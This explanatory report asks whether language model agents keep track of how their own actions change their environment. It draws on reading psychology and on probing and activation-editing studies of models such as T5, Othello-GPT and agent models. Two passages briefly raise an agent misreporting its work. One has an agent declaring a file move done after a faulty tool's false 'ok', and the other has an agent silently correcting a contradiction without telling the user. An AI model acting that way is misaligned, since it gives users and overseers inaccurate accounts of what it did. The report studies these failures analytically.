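# Do language model agents keep track of how their own actions change the world?

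## What an agent has to keep track of

A language model agent is a language model with access to tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text is commands, which a surrounding program carries out by, for example, editing a file, changing a row in a database or sending an email. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent changes the things it works on, so each of its actions can make something it read earlier false. After an agent books the last seat on a flight, the list of free seats it fetched a few minutes earlier is wrong.

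To act sensibly, the agent needs some idea of the current state of the world, which may have changed since it last looked. People keep track of such changes with little effort. Someone who has moved the car keys from the hook to a coat pocket later looks in the coat. It is unclear whether a language model does this in the same way, or even needs to, since it usually has the transcript of its work and can often just look again.

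### The agent loop

Developers call the program around the model a scaffold. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model its context, which is all the text the model has to work from, including the task, a description of the tools, and what has happened so far. The model writes a continuation that ends in an action, such as a shell command. The scaffold runs the command, appends the action and the tool's output to the context, and sends the context back. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished or the run hits a limit on time or text.

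In this report, a receipt is the reply that a tool returns after an action, such as "ok" or an error message. The record is everything in the context about what happened (the task, the past actions, the receipts, and the model's earlier reasoning). *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team on language models that simulate environments, makes a similar distinction between trajectories that contain only actions and observations and trajectories that also include the agent's thinking.

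The model's weights stay fixed while it works, and in the ordinary setup only the context carries over from one turn to the next. Servers cache intermediate results to save time, but those results are computed from the same text and add no information. An agent can write notes to a file, but it has to read the file back into its context to use them.

Now let s(t) stand for the world state at step t, that is, the actual condition of the environment, and let a(t) be the agent's action. Then

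s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)),

where T is the rule by which the environment responds to actions. The agent does not get to see s(t+1). It gets a reply, o(t+1) = O(s(t), a(t)), and the reply is a partial observation, because many different states can produce the same one. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write the new state and the reply together as a random draw that depends on s(t) and a(t), which leaves room for chance. Their illustration is a deletion. Removing a file may print nothing informative, yet an attempt to read that file many turns later should produce an error.

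The formula also separates two things an agent could know. T is general knowledge, such as what a delete command does on any computer. The current s(t) is specific to this run, so the agent can't learn it from training.

How much an agent needs to track its own effects depends on the environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes web search as stateless because any state is in the conversation history, whereas a terminal or desktop operating system has an internal state that changes with each action. An agent working in a terminal may therefore have hundreds of its own effects to track, while one that only searches the web has few.

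### Moving report.txt

Suppose an agent works in a directory that holds a file, `report.txt`, and an empty folder, `archive`. It lists the directory and sees both names. As instructed, it runs `mv report.txt archive`, and the tool returns "ok". After a dozen turns of other work, the agent has to open the report and correct a date.

The world state includes the fact that the file is now at `archive/report.txt`. A fact like this, about one thing at one moment, is an entity state. The record contains the old listing, the move command and the "ok", but none of these gives the new path outright, so the model has to work it out from the command and what it knows about `mv`. The old listing remains in the context as a stale record, a statement that was true when it entered and is now false. The internal representation is whatever the model represents internally about the file's location, and the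 next action is the path it types next. Any of these four things, the world state, the record, the internal representation and the next action, can fail to match the others.

The record can fail to determine the world state even when every tool works properly. If the folder `archive` had not existed, the same command would have renamed the file to `archive`, and the receipt would still have been "ok". Only the earlier listing rules this out. A faulty tool might also return "ok" when nothing has moved. If the agent then reports that the job is done, it has produced a false success, a claim of completion that the world state contradicts.

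The model may also get the location wrong when the record is adequate, perhaps because the listing states the location while the move command only implies it. Or it could get the location right but act on the wrong one. If asked where the report is, it would answer "in archive", but its next command repeats the old path, which appears in five earlier commands and is easy to copy.

The opposite case is the most likely to mislead an observer. An agent with no idea where the file is can search for `report.txt`, open whatever turns up and correct the date. It can also try the old path, get an error, and then look around until it finds the file. Someone who checks only whether the final date is right cannot distinguish these agents from one that knew the location all along.

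Some engineers build the separation in by hand. Long and colleagues had one language model simulate the environment for another, and gave the simulating model three separate stores: fixed knowledge of how the environment behaves, a record of what is currently true, and a memory of what happened before. The record of the current state is deliberately incomplete. If it doesn't list a file, the system treats the file's existence as unknown rather than assuming it is absent. Across nine environments, this setup predicted the environment's replies better than ordinary prompting, and a task agent's actions in the simulation more often remained valid when the researchers replayed them in the real environment.

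This is some evidence that a single flat transcript is poorly suited to tracking state. The evidence is limited because the system also had a library of rules from past runs and a check on every proposed change, so the comparison with plain prompting does not isolate the effect of the state store. The model was also simulating the environment and tracking another agent's actions, so the result does not show whether such a store would help a model track its own actions.

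### Narrated, external and own change

The report could have ended up in the folder in other ways. A text might describe the move ("Anna put the report in the archive"), which we call a narrated change. A colleague might tidy the directory while the agent is busy elsewhere, which is an external change. If the agent runs the command itself, the move is an own change.

With other people at work in the environment, the rule T needs a further argument e(t) for what they did:

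s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t), e(t)).

The agent has a(t) in its record because it wrote a(t) itself, but it has no trace of e(t) until a later reply reveals it. A perfect reasoner who knew the starting state and the rule could therefore work out the effects of its own actions from the record alone, provided the tools did what they normally do. It could not work out a colleague's tidying by reasoning alone, but checking again at sensible moments would help. A test with external changes therefore largely measures whether an agent checks, and an agent could do badly on it while tracking its own edits perfectly.

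Narrated change is the easiest kind to test. A researcher writes a short story in which objects move, asks where one of them is, and checks the answer. There are several reasons a good score on such a test might not carry over to agents.

A story has no world state apart from its text. If the story says Anna put the report in the archive, the report is in the archive. An agent's command, however, can fail, partly succeed, or do something its author didn't intend. A story also usually states the result of a change, while an agent's record often contains only an instruction and an acknowledgement, from which the model must derive the result. Finally, the question at the end of the story, such as "Where is the report?", directs the model to the relevant fact when it needs it. Nobody asks an agent this question when it is about to open a file, so it has to remember and use the location unprompted,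 in the middle of doing something else, and possibly many pages of logs after the file was moved.

An agent's own changes may also be easier to track in one respect. The agent chose the change, usually for a reason, and may have written that reason down, so the transcript can hold more about the change than a passing sentence in a story would. But writing down intentions also creates a hazard, since a plan to move a file can look much like a completed move in the transcript. Only experiments on agents can settle which effect is stronger. Success with stories shows that a model can combine a starting state with a later change, but not that it will do so for the effects of its own commands.

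### Looking inside the model

Distinguishing what a model represents from what it types requires examining its computation. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces its output one token at a time. It writes the path `archive/report.txt` as several tokens, choosing each based on everything before it.

A language model turns input into output through layers, which are typically several dozen processing steps that run in a fixed order. At every layer, the model has a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token position.

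The residual stream is the running total of the layers' outputs at one token position. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result, so later layers can still use information from earlier ones.

Attention moves information between positions. When the model is about to write the path, attention can bring in "archive" from the move command a dozen turns back, or the bare file name from the old listing. In the standard design, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations over the old listing do not change after the model first processes it, and any correction has to happen at later positions.

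A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the model's activations, such as whether `report.txt` is in `archive`. If the probe is accurate on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect what a model does. A researcher runs the model on two records that differ in one detail, such as whether a file goes to `archive` or `drafts`, and copies some activations from the `archive` run into the `drafts` run. If the path in the output switches to `archive`, the copied activations affect the model's output.

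Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Once a line such as "the report is now in archive" is in the record, the model can copy the location from it in later turns instead of working it out again. The written reasoning may not match the computation that led to the action, so it is only indirect evidence of what the model has represented.

A probe and a direct question to the model each give an estimate of how the model represents the state, which we can call a state readout. The two readouts can disagree, and further work is then needed to decide which, if either, reflects what the model uses to choose its next action.

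### How long the tasks are

Agents already finish long pieces of work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation nonprofit METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put this at around 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites The Information, recent models including GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The exact length is uncertain because most of the human times in the new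 task set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time barely changed. Everyday work also looks much harder than the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, estimates on METR's scale are 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal figure for real tasks and 41 times higher than Google's.

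Even if results like these overstate what agents can do, agents must track the effects of their actions to some extent. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent that did not track the effects of its edits at all could hardly complete such a task.

The form this tracking takes is a separate question. A task that takes a person a week may involve far fewer changes of state than its length suggests, since METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people and often write in one go what a person would build up by trial. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which would include trying an old path, getting an error and searching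 for the right one. A person may also sometimes supply what the agent has lost track of. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites a proof by Richens and colleagues (2025) that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. The Qwen Team uses "world model" to mean a model that takes a state and an action and gives the next state, which corresponds to T. An agent can have learned T and still have the wrong s(t), for example if it knows what `mv` does but types a file's old path forty turns after moving it.

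## Situation models in human readers

A person who reads "Anna put the report in the archive" learns where the report is, and may still know this long after forgetting the sentence's wording. Psychologists explain this by supposing that readers build a situation model, a mental representation of the situation a text describes rather than of its wording. Their experiments study changes that are described in narratives.

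*Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reports that before the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists took comprehension to mean storing and retrieving a representation of the text itself. Two books published in 1983, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, shifted attention to the situation a text describes. Both books kept the idea that readers also remember the text.

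A situation model also differs from a schema, which is general knowledge of how a type of situation usually goes. A schema for restaurants covers waiters, menus and bills, while a situation model covers one particular lunch. This is close to the difference between an environment's rule T and its current state s(t).

### Wording, propositions and situation

Van Dijk and Kintsch distinguished three levels of memory for a text. The surface level is the literal wording. The textbase is a network of the claims the text makes, regardless of wording. The situation model combines those claims with the reader's own knowledge.

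An experiment by Fletcher and Chrysler (1990) separates the levels. As Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2007) describe it in *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation*, people read ten short stories, one of them about a man who collects art. From cheapest to most expensive, his pieces are a rug (which the story also calls a carpet), a painting, a necklace, a vase and a statue. Afterwards the readers saw a sentence from the story without its last word, roughly "The necklace cost more than the ...", and chose between two endings.

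The right ending was "carpet". When the alternative was "rug", only memory for the wording could help, because the two words mean the same thing here. When the alternative was "painting", the two endings expressed different propositions, but both were true in the story, since the necklace also cost more than the painting. When the alternative was "vase", the wrong ending also made the sentence false. Readers beat chance on the first choice, did better on the second and did best on the third. So they remembered some of the wording, but they remembered the propositions better and the price order best.

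Nothing changes in that story. Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987) ran a more relevant experiment, reported in *Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension*. Participants read short stories in which a character either kept an object with him or left it behind. In one, John warms up and then either puts on his sweatshirt or takes it off before he goes jogging. The story continued with John but didn't mention the sweatshirt again. Participants then saw the word "sweatshirt" and had to indicate whether it had occurred in the story.

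Readers took longer to respond if John had taken the sweatshirt off. Both versions had the same propositional structure and mentioned the word equally far back, so a reader who had stored only the text should have retrieved it equally easily in both. A third experiment measured how long people took to read a later sentence that referred back to the sweatshirt, with similar results.

Langston, Kramer and Glenberg, in *The Representation of Space in Mental Models derived from Text*, found little support for the idea that readers hold something like a map in mind, on which things near the main character are easier to bring to mind. In one of their texts, Sam arranges decorations in an aquarium. He puts a plastic diver to the right of a castle, a rock under the diver, and seaweed to the left or right of the rock. Seaweed on the left ends up next to the castle, though the text never relates the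 two. In seven experiments, this kind of closeness had no consistent effect on how quickly readers responded to the castle.

Langston and colleagues suggest that the result of the earlier experiment depended on attachment. John's sweatshirt moves with him only while he is wearing it. An agent meets the same kind of dependency when it moves a folder and every file inside moves too. The seaweed is more like an unstated consequence of the record, which readers did not seem to work out automatically.

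### The event-indexing model

Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed the event-indexing model, a general account of what readers track, in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995). A reader breaks a story into events, roughly one per verb, and indexes each event on five dimensions: time, space, protagonist, causation and intention. The more indexes a new event shares with the relevant parts of the situation model so far, the easier it is to add.

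Zwaan and Radvansky illustrate this with a student, Peter, who takes an elevator to the fifth floor to find out what his professor thinks of a draft. He walks to the office and knocks, and the professor looks up. That last event has the following indexes.

| Dimension | Index of "the professor looked up" | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Just after the knock | A jump to the following week |
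| Space | The office on the fifth floor | A cut to the lobby |
| Protagonist | The professor, whom Peter came to see | A character nobody has mentioned |
| Causation | The knock | An event that nothing earlier explains |
| Intention | Peter's wish to hear about his draft | An action unrelated to any goal in the story |

The relevant part of the model may come from an earlier sentence. If Peter runs into a friend by the elevator and they chat, the reader keeps his goal of seeing the professor available until he has achieved it or given it up.

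In the original test, people grouped verbs from a story by how closely they seemed to belong together. The chance that they grouped two verbs together rose almost linearly with the number of indexes the two events shared, and each dimension had its own effect. Reading times provide further evidence, since breaks in time and in causation each slow people down.

Zwaan and Radvansky acknowledge that the model has gaps. It gives all five dimensions equal weight and treats them as independent, although they interact. For example, the grammar of "John fell; he stepped on the banana peel" doesn't show that the step came first, so readers infer the order from knowing that banana peels make people slip. The model also doesn't record which of two linked events came first or which caused the other. It predicts when an update should be hard, but little about what the reader believes afterwards.

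That second matter is the important one for an agent, but in 1998 Zwaan and Radvansky knew of no study of how readers update the characteristics of a person or an object. They also found no strong evidence that readers keep track of locations unless asked to. Readers do seem to follow an object that matters to the plot. In one study, people responded faster to the word "pushpin" when the character might step on the pin than when it was irrelevant, even before anything had happened. So people are selective about tracking the kinds of facts an agent needs most often, such as where a file is or whether it is locked.

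### Good-enough comprehension

People also misread simple sentences. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Ferreira and colleagues argued in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002) that such errors are a normal result of how comprehension works. Listeners rarely have to prove that they have understood every detail, so they build a representation that is good enough for their next task, which may be as simple as nodding at the right moment.

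*The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007) describes some misreadings that are hard to attribute to carelessness. When asked after reading "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", most people agree that Mary bathed the baby. The sentence only makes sense if Mary bathed herself, but readers first take "the baby" as the object of "bathed", and they keep that reading after the rest of the sentence has ruled it out. The question might have reminded people of the mistaken reading, so Patson and colleagues asked them to recall the sentence instead, and most still recalled Mary bathing the baby.

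Spoken corrections leave similar traces. Listeners were less likely to accept "I want you to put uh drop the ball" as grammatical than the same sentence without the slip. In Ferreira and Patson's explanation, "put" lingers even though the speaker replaces it with "drop" a second later, and it leads listeners to expect a place for the ball to go.

How deeply people process a text also depends on their task. Readers normally work out why someone unhappy with his dental health would phone a dentist, but in an experiment by Singer and Halldorson (1996) they showed no sign of doing so when proofreading. Later experiments have supported some parts of the good-enough account and not others, but people are clearly an imperfect standard. A language model that makes an occasional error about a story may be doing no worse than a student, and a fair comparison needs people with the same task and the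 same reason to get it right.

### Tests for a maintained model

On Zwaan and Radvansky's account, a reader builds a small model of the current clause and then works it into the larger model of everything so far. If M(n) is the reader's model after clause n, and c(n) is that clause, then

M(n) = U(M(n−1), c(n)),

where U is the process of updating. Sometimes U only adds a detail, as when the reader learns that a jogger's shoes are blue. *How are mental simulations updated across sentences?* distinguishes this from transformation, in which the reader has to alter the existing model to fit something new. A moved file calls for the second kind, because its old location has to go.

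There is another way to get the right answer. A system could keep the clauses themselves and do nothing with them until someone asks a question q:

answer = F(c(1), ..., c(n), q).

People can't do this for long because they forget the wording. A language model that still has its transcript in view might not need to keep a running model of the situation at all.

People sometimes infer a fact only when they need it. After reading that someone pounded a nail into a wall, readers often remember a hammer that the text never mentioned. Corbett and Dosher (1978) showed that readers add the hammer at recall, not while reading as psychologists had first thought. A correct answer to a direct question therefore does not show that the answer was known before the question was asked. The side effects of keeping a situation model are better evidence, and research on readers suggests several.

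A system that maintains a model should need extra processing when the state changes, because it has to revise M(n), whereas a system that only stores text has one more sentence to store. But sentences that report a change may also be longer or contain rarer words, which would slow down even a reader who was tracking nothing. A language model sends every token through the same layers, so it could revise M(n) without slowing down, unless it writes out extra reasoning. Any difficulty in updating would then have to show up as errors or worse predictions.

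The new value should also replace the old one. Carreiras and colleagues (1997) gave people a text about a woman called Marta who either works as an economist or used to work as one. Over the next few sentences, readers recognised the word "economist" faster if it was her present job. The word was in the same place in both versions, so the difference must come from whether readers thought Marta was still an economist.

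Tests with two values are easier to pass by accident. If a story puts a key on a hook and then in a pocket, a system that repeats the last place mentioned will answer "pocket" without tracking anything. A careful test mentions the hook again after the move, so that this shortcut gives the wrong answer. A system could still pass by working out the answer only when asked, so success would not show that it had updated when the key moved. Traces of the old location would not prove that the system lacks a model either, because a good record of events includes what used to be true. Researchers disagree about whether human readers ever fully discard outdated information.

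In people, boundaries between events affect access to what came before. Zwaan (1996) wrote stories in which the next event followed "a moment later", "an hour later" or "a day later". Readers recognised words from before the shift faster after "a moment" than after an hour or a day, and the two longer gaps did not reliably differ. The amount of text in between was the same, which suggests that readers had started a new stretch of story time and that this made the earlier events less accessible. In an agent's log, a new phase of work usually comes with many pages of new text, so distance alone could produce the same pattern. The absence of the pattern would also be weak evidence that an agent lacks a situation model. Readers may set earlier events aside because they can't keep everything active, and a system with better access to its past has less reason to.

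A reader with an up-to-date model should notice contradictions. Albrecht and O'Brien (1995) described a character as a vegetarian and had her order a hamburger several sentences later, and readers slowed down at the order. The order is unremarkable by itself, so they must have connected it with the earlier sentence. But they may have compared only the words "vegetarian" and "hamburger", without using a model of the situation. Frank and colleagues note that one prominent theory of reading, the Resonance model, uses only concepts and propositions from the text. A system can also detect a problem and correct it without reporting it. Recordings of brain activity suggest that people who read about a fox shooting a poacher first take it to mean that the poacher shot the fox. An agent might likewise treat a contradiction as the user's slip and continue without mentioning it.

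Finally, action should follow the updated state. Most reading experiments don't test this, because participants only read, but translation comes close. Zwaan and colleagues (1998) had people translate French passages in which "elle" referred back to a thing, such as the Catholic tradition of France. To write "it" instead of "she", translators had to use the earlier sentence without being asked what the word referred to. American graduate students in a French department wrote "it" 90% of the time, while undergraduates in their third semester of French wrote "he" or "she" 63% of the time.

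The researchers took this as evidence that fluent translators build a situation model as they translate. But a translator might instead have learned to write "it" whenever no woman has appeared in the passage, which takes much less tracking. Some of the undergraduates may have known that "elle" meant the tradition and written "she" because they had learned the word that way.

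## Can entity states be read from a model's activations?

Psychologists have to infer a reader's situation model from reading times and mistakes, but researchers who study language models can also look at the activations. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas used activations to argue that models trained only on text represent the current state of the entities in a passage and update it as the passage goes on. The events were described to the models, not caused by them, so this is evidence about tracking changes described in text rather than the effects of a model's own actions.

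### Beakers and text adventures

The experiments used two early language models, BART and T5, and two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a simple adventure game in which a player opens doors and takes keys out of chests.

The researchers first trained the models to continue such texts. They then held the models' weights fixed and trained a linear probe on the activations. A linear probe computes Wh, where h is the list of activations and W is a table of learned weights. This gives a score for each possible answer, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score. The probe can only weigh and add the numbers in h, so it can't work out how liquid moves from beaker to beaker. If it gets the final contents right, the model has presumably worked out most of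 this already.

With T5, the probe got 75.5% of the beakers in Alchemy right. Always answering that a beaker was unchanged would score 62.7%, and a similar probe on an untrained network scored 64.9%. In TextWorld, the probe got 96.9% of entities right, against 81.8% for always naming the most common state. It got every entity in a situation right much less often, 14.3% of the time in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld.

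In Alchemy, the probe read a beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that gave its initial contents. This is possible because BART and T5 have an encoder, in which each word's activations can depend on later words as well as earlier ones. An agent's model usually has no such encoder, so a probe for the updated state has to use activations at positions after the change.

Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the activations. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. They ran the model on the first text, but replaced the activations over the description of the second beaker with those from the other text. If these activations encode the state, the mixture should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with both being empty 75.4% of the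 time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, then checked which beakers the probe got right. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so in 62.7% of cases the correct answer was just the initial contents. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had held something was now empty, which can be inferred from an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" alone. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the initial contents with later changes. The probe was right in 3.1% of those cases, compared with 86.8% of the others.

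This removes most of the support that the accuracy figures gave. The edit is stronger evidence, because it changed what the model wrote. But it also involved emptied beakers, so it shows at most that the activations carried something like "this beaker is now empty", not that the model could follow a beaker through two pourings.

The same problem would arise with an agent. Most files in a directory listing stay where they are, so a probe for the location of a randomly chosen file could score very well without detecting any moves.

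### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster thought the fault might lie with the data, so they did not conclude that language models can't track entities. They built a cleaner test, which again uses changes described in text and scores the model's answers. Each scenario describes seven boxes that hold up to three objects each, such as a book or a rock. Twelve operations follow, and each one puts objects into a box, removes them or moves them to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains ...", and the answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. Each scenario yields 91 questions, one per box at the start and after every operation.

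Any of the objects could plausibly be in any box, and no operation simply empties a box, so single words reveal little about a box's contents. Kim and Schuster also reported accuracy by the number of operations that had affected the box, so copying the initial description scores well only for unchanged boxes. Their baseline guessed at random among the objects mentioned in the same clause as the box.

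GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the initial contents. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 consistently beat the baseline, and still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to a box. When the operations included "move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3", which requires the model to work out what is being moved, its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as changes accumulated. An agent that moves a folder without listing the files in it faces a similar problem.

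T5 reached near-perfect accuracy after training on the task itself. The same network without pretraining on text mostly predicted that the boxes were empty. So pretraining gave T5 something useful for tracking the boxes' contents, even though the probe found little in the hard Alchemy cases.

Kim and Schuster suspected that training on computer code made the difference, since code requires keeping track of variables and the GPT-3.5 models had seen a lot of it. OpenAI disclosed too little to settle this. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore compared open models with versions given further training on code. On boxes whose contents had changed, the code versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters did consistently better, as did DeepSeek's code model. Neither the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 nor its code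 version beat the baseline on these boxes. The best model overall, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama trained to follow instructions, got 64.9% of them right.

Additional training on mathematics did not consistently help, though most of the mathematical datasets were far smaller. The comparison also did not include models with the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, which might have helped too.

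These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they reveal little about what an agent can do today. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) disputes the claim that tracking requires either large models or special training on code. It replaces the numbered boxes with more natural stories, on which people also make many mistakes, and finds tracking in models with fewer than a billion parameters. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses the boxes again to study how models reach their answers. Current models can also write out the contents of every box after each operation, whereas the 2023 prompts required the final contents straight away. It is still good practice, though, to separate changed from unchanged entities.

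### From decoding to use

Even if a probe correctly decodes an entity's state after that state has changed, we need to know two more things to conclude that the model uses a representation of it. The model, rather than the probe, must have computed the state, and the model's output must depend on the information the probe decodes.

A flexible probe with enough training examples can learn to do the task itself. Even an untrained network retains some information about its input, and the probe may compute the answer from that. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which researchers train the same probe on labels that have the same form but are unrelated to the property being studied. If the probe does equally well on the control task, its accuracy on the original task is poor evidence about the model.

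Li, Nye and Andreas ran a similar check by reading an entity's state from the activations for words that named a different entity. In Alchemy, a probe given the wrong beaker's words did barely better than always guessing the most common state. In TextWorld, the probe's score with T5 fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. It could tell whether a chest was open from the words "old key" about as well as from the word "chest". The model may spread the state over the whole text, or the probe may have learned some regularities of the game.

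Testing whether the output depends on the state requires an intervention, and the best-known example comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. The transcripts listed only the squares played, which makes the state of the board hard to recover because each move also flips enemy discs. Even so, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

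A nonlinear probe, which has an extra processing step that lets it learn more complicated patterns, misread 1.7% of the board's squares, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc's colour flipped, and checked the model's predictions against the legal moves on that board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the model was not just recalling a similar game.

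That is much stronger evidence than decoding alone, but it shows that the board representation can affect the output, not that every prediction depends on it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that from about the middle of the game, the same model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. When few squares remain empty, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions. An agent could likewise represent a file's new location and use it in some commands, but copy the old path in others.

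Nanda and colleagues also showed that a linear probe can fail even when the model represents the board linearly. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had never got below 20% error, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues had concluded that the model's representation was nonlinear. When Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The model had encoded the board relative to the player about to move, so the activations for a black disc changed with every move even when the disc stayed put.

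With the right labels, a much simpler edit also worked:

x' = x + αv,

where x is the residual stream, v is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength. Adding this one vector at each layer reduced the errors to 0.10 per position. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since applied new probes to several other language models.

A failed probe therefore shows only that the information isn't where the researchers looked, in the form they looked for. The same is true of the 3.1% result in Alchemy, where a probe on other words or with other labels might have found more.

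### Taxi rides through Manhattan

A probe can be accurate even when a language model's behaviour seems to rule out a sensible model of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection 91% to 99% of the time.

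Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has the state right. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows. A player who picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are almost never full. They therefore compared pairs of routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A model that has the state right should accept the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on the shortest routes or on noisy versions of them scored 0.10 and 0.05, and a model trained on random walks scored 0.50. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained physically impossible streets. When they replaced half of the turns with random legal detours, the first two models never produced a valid route.

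Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the random-walk model and found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least nine times out of ten that the taxi was there. Editing the encoded position usually made the model turn as if the taxi were at the new place. In all 94 pairs of routes they inspected that had failed the comparison, the activations gave the correct shared intersection where the routes met. The errors came later, on long and unusual rides, when the signal for the current position weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

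In agent terms, the random-walk model had learned the rule T, which says where each turn leads, but sometimes lost track of the current state s(t). The criticism still stands for the models trained on short routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections by the same measure. Training data seems to matter a great deal, and an agent trained mostly on smooth, successful runs might have a similar weakness when something forces it off the usual path.

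### Training models to describe the state

If ordinary training already produced good representations of state, explicitly teaching a model about state should add little. In *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2022) tested a way of doing this called SituationSupervision. They trained an extra component to write out facts such as "the door is locked" from the same activations that BART used to continue the text. This training pushed information about the state into those activations. They instead prompted GPT-3 to write a description of the state before each continuation.

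After training on 1,000 TextWorld examples, BART wrote continuations that were possible in the game 79.4% of the time. Adding state descriptions to 500 of those examples, and using a procedure to fill in the rest, raised this to 83.4%. Adding 9,000 examples without descriptions instead had about the same effect (83.6%). Describing the state for 12 sentences in the prompt raised GPT-3's figure from 67.4% to 75.6%, though the researchers could afford only one run. In the published version, Li, Nye and Andreas (2023) report reducing errors by up to 16%.

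Ordinary training evidently left room for improvement, plausibly because most next words don't depend on whether a particular door is locked, so training gives only a weak signal about state. But the untreated model may have represented the door correctly and failed to use that information when writing the next sentence, so the gain doesn't show that the model lacked the state.

The choice of facts also mattered. Describing the complete state of the game, including rooms the player had not seen, gave 78.0%, no better than giving no description. Describing only known facts that could affect the next step gave 81.5%. Some of the benefit may come from learning which facts are worth tracking, and human readers also seem to track facts selectively. The prompting result has a simpler explanation, since the model can copy from the state it has written down. Models that reason in writing before they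 act may already get much of this benefit without special training.

### Probes on agents

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) used probes to study two Qwen2.5 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B acting as agents. In one task, the agent had to cross a five-by-five grid with obstacles, seeing only the adjacent cells at each step. The smallest model reached the goal in 12.6% of runs, and in 81.2% it went back and forth between the same actions at least once. Yet a linear probe could recover, with very high accuracy, the part of the map that the agent had seen.

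Luo and colleagues then trained a probe to rank the possible moves by how close they would bring the agent to the goal, given what the agent had seen so far. In 34% to 58% of the situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the agent preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In a simulated web shop, where the probe compared pairs of products to click on, it was right and the agent wrong in 40% to 44% of cases.

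Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of their options but don't reliably use it. But the probe was trained on correct answers, so it may have worked out the ranking of options from map information that the model never combined. A linear probe can do only a limited amount of this, and it did well even where the agent had to go around an obstacle. Still, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the agent's choices. A different direction, learned from how activations change when the value of an action changes, worked more reliably and improved results in both environments. So the direction that is easiest for a probe to read is not necessarily the one that drives the agent's choice.

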